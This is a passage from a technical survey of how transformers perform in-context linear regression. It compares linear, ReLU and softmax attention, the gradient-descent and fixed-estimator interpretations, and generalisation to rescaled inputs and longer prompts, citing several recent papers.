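The GPT-2 networks did much better than the linear layers. Those trained only on identity covariance predicted well on exponential variances at scale 1, where the corresponding linear layer is three times worse than predicting zero, but they failed at scales 4 and 9. Training on varied covariances helped at the larger scales, though the networks still did not match least squares at scale 9.

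The error also jumped when test prompts were longer than the training prompts, whatever the covariance. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is GPT-2's positional encodings, which are learned vectors that mark each position in the prompt. The vectors for positions beyond the training length keep their random starting values. The one-layer model has no positional encodings, and its error falls as prompts of the same kind get longer.

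These networks clearly do more than take one gradient step. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022), a transformer tested on 20-dimensional regression had a normalised error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The best single preconditioned gradient step has errors of 0.51 and 0.34, even when its weights are trained separately for each length.

More recent tests show that full transformers can also fail where the linear layer does not. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of one variable, with inputs and coefficients uniform on $(-1,1)$. At test time they kept the input distribution the same and drew the coefficients from wider ranges. Least squares stayed exact, but the transformers' mean squared error on straight lines rose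 from 0.000009 on the training range to 0.04 when the range was twice as wide and 27 when it was ten times as wide.

For a method that is linear in the labels, making the coefficients ten times larger would have multiplied the squared error by 100, to about 0.0009. The transformer's error was about 30,000 times larger than that, and more than half the error of predicting zero.

Naim and colleagues trace part of the collapse to the normalisation layer just before the output, which rescales its input to a bounded size. They prove that this puts a fixed bound on every prediction, whereas non-constant polynomials are unbounded. The predictions of a network they trained without this layer were not bounded in this way, but its error still rose sharply. Rescaling each prompt's labels before input and reversing this on the predictions did not remove the problem either.

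*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports a similar result for problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. The test changed the distribution of the targets but not the spectrum of the input matrices, so gradient descent should have converged as before. A 12-layer transformer generalised poorly, which the paper presents as a sign that such networks do not run standard numerical algorithms.

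### Gradient descent or a fixed linear estimator?

The one-layer theory is often cited as evidence that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. The matrix $A$ is set during training and is the same for every prompt, although "learning by gradient descent" suggests a model that fits itself to the prompt. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) describes the learned preconditioner in this literature as one that "can adapt to the data". In a single layer, the preconditioner adapts to the training data but not to the examples in a prompt.

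Von Oswald and colleagues hold that the trained layer does gradient descent. The layer matches a gradient step exactly on every prompt, including new ones, which supports this view. A fixed $A$ also fits, because ordinary gradient descent fixes its step size in advance. The view predicts the failure under rescaling as well, because a step size suited to inputs of one scale overshoots on larger ones. Newton's method would be unaffected, because it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the prompt's own $\hat\Lambda$. The factor $c^2$ is therefore expected of a gradient step and is evidence against least squares and a true Newton step.

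On the other reading, the layer is an estimator with constants fitted in training. It computes $g$, the average of the inputs each multiplied by its label, and multiplies it by the matrix that best predicts $w$ from $g$ on the training distribution. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) derives the same formula for polynomial features without mentioning a gradient step at this point. It presents the layer as an approximation to polynomial regression that is accurate when the prompt's covariance is close to the population covariance.

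For a single layer, the gradient descent and estimator readings describe the same function, so no test of the layer's predictions can distinguish them, but the estimator reading is more informative. Any estimator of the form $Ag$ counts as a preconditioned gradient step for some $A$, including $A=0$, so calling the layer gradient descent rules out the two extra terms in its prediction but does not specify $A$. The estimator reading also predicts $A$ and how it changes with the training prompts' length, noise, task covariance and input covariance. For example, it explains why the step size is zero on random quadratic functions.

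The gradient reading has more to offer once there are several layers, because it predicts what an additional layer does. If the first layer takes a step with matrix $A_1$ and the second a step with $A_2$, the resulting coefficient vector is

$$\big(A_1+A_2-A_2\hat\Lambda A_1\big)\,g .$$

The matrices are fixed, but their combination now depends on the prompt's covariance. Suppose each step has size 1, which suits inputs of variance 1, and a long prompt has inputs of variance $s$. After $k$ steps the network recovers a fraction $1-(1-s)^k$ of each coefficient. At $s=\frac12$ it recovers 50% after one step and 97% after five. At $s=4$ each step makes the error larger. Gradient descent with fixed steps should therefore still work under moderate changes in covariance but fail beyond a threshold.

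The GPT-2 results of 2023 fit that pattern loosely. But gradient descent from zero is exactly linear in the labels at any depth, and so are least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty. The collapse that Naim and colleagues found under larger coefficients is therefore evidence against all of these as a full description of what their transformers do. The one-layer result is unaffected, since the linear layer's predictions do not collapse under larger coefficients. Ahn and colleagues concede that it is hard to define mathematically what it would mean for a transformer to learn gradient descent for general functions.

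A network that really adapted to each prompt would have to do something equivalent to dividing by the prompt's covariance. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that deeper transformers can approximate ridge regression on the prompt's examples to any accuracy, and that for least squares the number of layers need only grow logarithmically. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training finds them.

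Two recent papers construct closed-form solutions for very simple regression problems, where the main obstacle is the division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses masked linear attention, and *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses a normalisation layer to divide. In the second paper's experiments, some trained networks relied mainly on the normalisation layer but also used another mechanism that the construction doesn't include. Training used a penalty that favours sparse weights, and the target was the least squares estimate itself. All the test queries came from the training distribution, so the experiments don't show whether the learned division would still work if the inputs changed.

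## Softmax and ReLU in place of linear attention

Attention layers in practice pass their scores through a softmax, which the theory so far leaves out. Theorem 5 of Ahn and colleagues concerns a variant with a ReLU. With $p=r=0$, the linear, ReLU and softmax layers all predict

$$\hat y=u\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,y_i ,$$

and differ only in the weight $a_i$ that an example receives. With $s_i=x_i^\top Ux_q$ for the score, the weight is $s_i/N$ in the linear layer, $\max(s_i,0)/N$ with a ReLU on the scores, and $e^{s_i}/\sum_je^{s_j}$ with a softmax.

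These weights do not depend on the labels, so the prediction is still linear in the labels. By the sign-flip symmetry, $p$ and $r$ also stay at zero during training if they start there. But the proof that they are zero at the optimum no longer applies. If $r$ is nonzero, the labels enter the scores and pass through a nonlinear function, which can produce new terms that are odd in the labels. These terms could improve the prediction.

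### One ReLU head takes a noisy gradient step

Since $\max(s,0)=\frac12s+\frac12|s|$, the ReLU layer's prediction splits into two parts:

$$\hat y=\tfrac12u\,x_q^\top U^\top g+\frac{u}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,|x_i^\top Ux_q| .$$

The first part is a preconditioned gradient step. The second is pure noise for Gaussian inputs, because replacing $x_i$ by $-x_i$ reverses the sign of its term. Repeating the earlier moment calculation for noiseless labels and $w$ from $N(0,I)$ gives the best weights as

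$$\tfrac12uU=\Big[\Big(1+\frac3N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{2\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}I\Big]^{-1}.$$

This has the same form as $\Gamma^{-1}$, with more shrinkage to limit the extra noise. In the running example (variances 4 and 1, ten examples), the error is 1.98, compared with 1.11 for the linear layer. With isotropic inputs in high dimension, one ReLU head needs about twice as many examples as the linear layer to reach the same error.

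A second head removes the difference. Because $\max(s,0)-\max(-s,0)=s$, two ReLU heads with opposite signs of $u$ and $U$ reproduce the linear layer exactly.

### Long prompts make the softmax linear

For Gaussian inputs, a softmax average over a very long prompt is a linear function of the query. Let $a=Ux_q$. Completing the square shows that multiplying the density of $N(0,\Lambda)$ by $e^{a^\top x}$ gives, up to a constant, the density of $N(\Lambda a,\Lambda)$. The softmax divides out the constant, so the weighted average of the inputs tends to $\Lambda Ux_q$, and the prediction tends to

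$$\hat y\to u\,w^\top\Lambda Ux_q .$$

The linear layer has the same limit, so the prediction is again exact when $uU=\Lambda^{-1}$ and fails in the same way when the inputs are rescaled.

The Gaussian assumption matters more here than it did for the linear layer. If the input coordinates are independent and take the values $-1$ and $1$ with equal probability, the weighted average of the $j$-th coordinate tends to $\tanh(a_j)$ as the prompt grows, so the prediction remains nonlinear in the query no matter how long the prompt is.

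Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, use the linear limit to transfer Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof to softmax attention. They first bound the distance between the layer's output on $N$ tokens and its limit. If the tokens have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation of order $\rho\ge1$, the expected squared distance is at most

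$$c_1\,\rho^6\,\frac{\ln N}{N^{c_2/\rho^2}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the layer's weights. The gradients obey similar bounds, with $\rho^{12}$ and $(\ln N)^2$ for the key-query matrix. The exponent $c_2/\rho^2$ can be small, so the guaranteed convergence can be far slower than the usual $1/N$.

The proof is difficult because $e^{s_i}$ has heavy tails even when the tokens do not. When no weight is exceptionally large, the proof uses ordinary concentration inequalities. Otherwise, it bounds the weighted average by the largest token.

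For the training result, Boursier and Boyer compare gradient flow on prompts of length $N$ with gradient flow on infinite prompts, starting from the same weights. The two stay close over any fixed period if $N$ is large enough, so the period can be chosen long enough for the infinite-prompt flow to come near its minimum. The finite-prompt loss is then also low, and gradient flow cannot raise it again. So for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt length beyond which the final loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the infinite-prompt minimum, which is zero without label noise.

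This requires the infinite-prompt flow to stay bounded and very large values of $\rho$ to be rare across prompts. For linear regression, the theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs with an invertible covariance and the special initialization used in the linear convergence proof, with $p=r=0$. The printed limit on the initialization scale has $\|\Lambda\|_{op}$ where the linear theorem implies its square root. The theorem gives no rate or explicit prompt length. It shows only that the weights pass close to the linear solution at some time, not that they converge at a fixed $N$.

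### Geometric convergence on a different regression task

*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* uses the same Gaussian limit and does obtain a rate, but for a task without in-context learning. One fixed matrix $\Phi$ generates all the labels, with $y_i=\Phi x_i$ plus noise. The tokens contain only inputs, and the labels appear only in the training loss. The network therefore has to store $\Phi$ in its weights instead of inferring a new $w$ from the labels in each prompt, as the in-context layer must.

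For a single layer with value matrix $V$ and merged key-query matrix $K$, the output in the long-context limit is $(I+V\Lambda K^\top)x$. The skip connection supplies the identity, so training must make $V\Lambda K^\top$ equal $\Phi-I$.

The paper's algorithm, Hera, rescales each layer's tokens to have identity covariance and takes gradient steps in the matching coordinates. This is equivalent to preconditioning the weight updates in the original coordinates. In the rescaled coordinates, the long-context loss is the squared distance between a target matrix and a product of two trainable matrices (or a sum of such products, if there are several layers). This loss no longer depends on the input covariance, which slowed learning in low-variance directions in the linear theory. Hera also keeps the key-query matrix small so that the softmax stays close to its linear limit, and enlarges the value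 matrix to compensate.

This preconditioning multiplies the gradient of the training loss and is used only during training. It differs from the matrix $A$, which the trained layer applies to every new prompt.

The convergence theorem covers a variant called Hera-PSD, which adds a regulariser and restricts each layer's contribution to positive semidefinite matrices. The excess error falls exponentially with the number of steps until it reaches a floor, which shrinks as $1/n$ in the number of training examples, up to logarithmic factors. Neither the rate nor the floor gets worse with more layers. The theorem requires $(\Phi-I)\Lambda^{1/2}$ to be symmetric and positive definite, which allows $\Phi=2I$ but excludes $\Phi=\frac12I$.

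Hera itself has no convergence proof, but it did better in the paper's experiment, which involved forecasting a chaotic system. Its test error was 0.04, compared with 0.27 for Hera-PSD, 1.83 for Muon and 2.22 for AdamW, a variant of Adam.

### A single softmax head becomes a kernel smoother

With shorter prompts, the softmax average is noisier than a plain average because a few examples receive much of the weight. For a given query, the scores are Gaussian with variance $v=x_q^\top U^\top\Lambda Ux_q$. The noise depends on the sum of the squared weights, which for long prompts is about

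$$\sum_i a_i^2\approx\frac1N\cdot\frac{\mathbb E[e^{2s}]}{\mathbb E[e^{s}]^2}=\frac{e^v}{N}.$$

The softmax average is therefore about as noisy as a plain average of $Ne^{-v}$ examples.

This breaks the rescaling symmetry of the linear layer, in which only the product $uU$ matters. For $\Lambda=I$ and infinitely long prompts, the linear flow converges to $u=d^{1/4}$ and $U=d^{-1/4}I$, so $v$ is about $\sqrt d$ for a typical query. In 100 dimensions, a softmax with these weights is as noisy as an average over 22,000 times fewer examples. This suggests how long the prompts in the large-prompt theorem may have to be, and why the weights need not stay near the linear solution when prompts are shorter.

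To find a better scale for isotropic inputs, let $U=\omega I$ and draw $w$ from $N(0,I/d)$, so that the signal in a label has variance 1. The average label is then about $\omega\,w^\top x_q$, and $u$ has to be roughly $1/\omega$ to undo the factor $\omega$. This multiplies the noise as well. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $v=d\omega^2$, its contribution to the error is about

$$\frac{d(1+\sigma^2)}{N}\cdot\frac{e^v}{v}.$$

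The factor $e^v/v$ is smallest at $v=1$, where it equals $e\approx2.72$. The best single head therefore has $\omega=1/\sqrt d$ and needs about 2.7 times as many examples as the linear layer.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, prove that gradient flow finds these weights. In their problem, each label is a vector whose entries belong to separate regression tasks, each using its own block of input coordinates. One head takes over each task, while the other heads' contributions to that task become negligible. If there is only one task, the winning head has

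$$\omega\to\frac1{\sqrt d},\qquad u\to\frac{\sqrt d}{1+e\,d(1+\sigma^2)/N}.$$

They train the key, query, value and output matrices separately. The loss first plateaus for a time inversely proportional to the starting value of $\omega$, then drops suddenly. The proof requires isotropic inputs, long prompts with $d/N$ held roughly constant, and small positive starting weights that line up with the tasks, with one head clearly ahead of the others on each task. The guarantee holds only for a period exponential in the square root of the key dimension.

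Chen and colleagues describe the trained head as a kernel smoother, a method that averages the labels of nearby examples. If all the inputs have the same length, the weights are proportional to $\exp(-\frac\omega2\|x_i-x_q\|^2)$, which is a Gaussian kernel. But this kernel is so wide that the average effectively covers $N/e$ examples. For long prompts, the layer also multiplies the average by roughly $\sqrt d$, which an ordinary smoother would not do. So the kernel description is compatible with the linear limit, and both give $w^\top x_q$ for long prompts.

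Huang, Cheng and Liang's *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (2023) reaches the opposite extreme, as Chen and colleagues point out. Its inputs come from a fixed set of orthogonal vectors, and its labels have no noise. The trained softmax head puts most of its weight on examples whose input is identical to the query, so its prediction is approximately their label. This suits the data because, when the coefficients are independent, an example with an orthogonal input contains no information about the query's label. A linear layer with $U=I$ would return a multiple of the label that grows with the number of matching examples, while the softmax divides by that number. With noisy labels, relying on a few examples would leave their noise in the prediction.

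### Positive and negative heads

In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the key and query weights start equal and stay equal, so each entry of $\omega$ is a square and cannot become negative. He, Pan and colleagues (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, 2025) start all the weights at random instead, and their networks with two or more heads learn a different predictor.

The main experiments used five dimensions, isotropic inputs, 40 examples and noise variance 0.1, with 500,000 steps of Adam. In every head, the weights $p$ and $r$ ended near zero and $U$ near a multiple $\omega$ of the identity, which supports the pattern that the theorems assume from the start. A single head learned $\omega\approx0.52$ and $u\approx1.42$, close to the kernel smoother's predicted values of 0.45 and 1.63. With two heads, one had $\omega\approx0.127$ and $u\approx3.5$, and the other had the same values with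 both signs reversed.

Both the small scores and the opposite signs have a purpose. When $\omega$ is small, $e^{s}\approx1+s$ and the softmax weights are approximately

$$a_i\approx\frac1N\big(1+\omega\,\bar x_i^\top x_q\big),\qquad \bar x_i=x_i-\frac1N\sum_jx_j .$$

The 1 inside the bracket contributes the plain average of the labels, which contains no information about the query. A single head with small $\omega$ and large $u$ would amplify this useless term. The negative head subtracts it, leaving

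$$\hat y\approx\frac{2u\omega}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,\bar x_i^\top x_q ,$$

a gradient step on centred inputs. In the formula for the noise, the pair has $\sinh(v)/v$ in place of $e^v/v$. This factor falls to 1 as the scores shrink, so in the limit the pair pays no penalty relative to the linear layer apart from a small cost of centring. At the learned weights it is about 1.001. The best loss is approached only as $\omega\to0$ and $u\to\infty$, and the loss is nearly flat along the way, so the final $\omega$ depends on details such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

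| Layer | Examples needed for the same error, relative to linear attention |
|---|---|
| One ReLU head | 2 |
| Two opposite ReLU heads | 1 |
| One softmax head | 2.7 |
| Two opposite softmax heads with small scores | 1 |

These factors are for isotropic inputs in high dimension and weights with $p=r=0$.

He et al. call the step "debiased" because of the centring. When the inputs already have mean zero, centring only discards information, and the moment calculation shows that this has the same effect as removing exactly one example. The best step size for centred inputs is $N/(N+d+d\sigma^2)$, or 0.879 here, and the trained pair's value of $2u\omega$ was 0.887.

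Networks with three or four heads learned the same predictor. In a four-head run, one positive head balanced two negative ones, and the fourth had near-zero weights. This matches the linear theory, in which extra heads do not lower the minimum loss for mean-zero tasks. The function that turns scores into weights also mattered little. He and colleagues replaced the exponential with $1+Cs$, $(1+Cs)^2$ and $1+\tanh(s)$, still dividing by the sum, and heads with opposite signs appeared each time.

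The preconditioner survives as well, although the evidence is experimental. With correlated inputs, the two heads learned $U$ and $-U$ for a matrix that was no longer a multiple of the identity. It had small entries two places off the diagonal, where $\Lambda^{-1}$ has zeros for the chosen covariance. He and colleagues conjecture that it is proportional to the linear layer's optimum, which includes the trace term for short prompts. For the centred step, the moment calculation gives a slightly different matrix,

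$$\Big[\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda+d\sigma^2}{N}I\Big]^{-1},$$

which lacks the factor $1+\frac1N$ on $\Lambda$. With 40 examples, the two are too similar for a plot of the weights to tell them apart.

The theory behind the opposite heads is less complete than the theory for linear attention. He et al. replace the true loss with an approximation that is accurate for long prompts and small weights. They prove that the gradient step minimizes this approximate loss among weights that already have the observed pattern.

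They also describe the trained network as nearly Bayes optimal up to a constant factor. In the high-dimensional limit, with their noise level and $d/N=\frac18$, their bound implies that its total error is at most 2.1 times the Bayes optimal error. Much of that total comes from label noise, which no predictor can remove. Excluding that contribution, the error is 0.014 for ridge regression, by Lu and colleagues' formula, and 0.12 for the gradient step.

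### Prompts longer than those in training

He et al. trained networks on prompts of 40 examples and tested them on prompts of 10 to 100. The softmax networks' error kept falling as prompts got longer, while linear attention's error began to rise soon after 40 examples.

The difference comes from the linear layer's normalisation. The layer divides by the number of examples, but He and colleagues keep this divisor at 40 for every test prompt, so with 100 examples the layer takes a step 2.5 times too long. Dividing by the actual number of examples, as in the theory of Zhang and colleagues, removes the problem. Softmax adjusts for the number of examples automatically because its weights always sum to one.

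The next table gives the errors that the formulas predict for this experiment. These errors exclude the label noise and are given as a fraction of the error of always predicting zero. The softmax column is for two opposite heads in the limit of small scores.

| Examples in the test prompt | Linear, divided by actual length | Linear, always divided by 40 | Two softmax heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
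| 40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.62 | 0.07 |

Boursier and Boyer seemingly reached the opposite conclusion with the same dimension and noise level. Linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention at every prompt length, although the gap narrowed as prompts grew. But they trained and tested their single-layer models at the same length, so automatic normalisation gave softmax no advantage. If their softmax layer had one head, as in their theory, the factor of 2.7 would explain the gap.

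Even with two heads, the softmax layer keeps the step size that suited its training prompts. With unlimited test examples, it would recover only 88% of each coefficient, compared with 86% for the linear layer.
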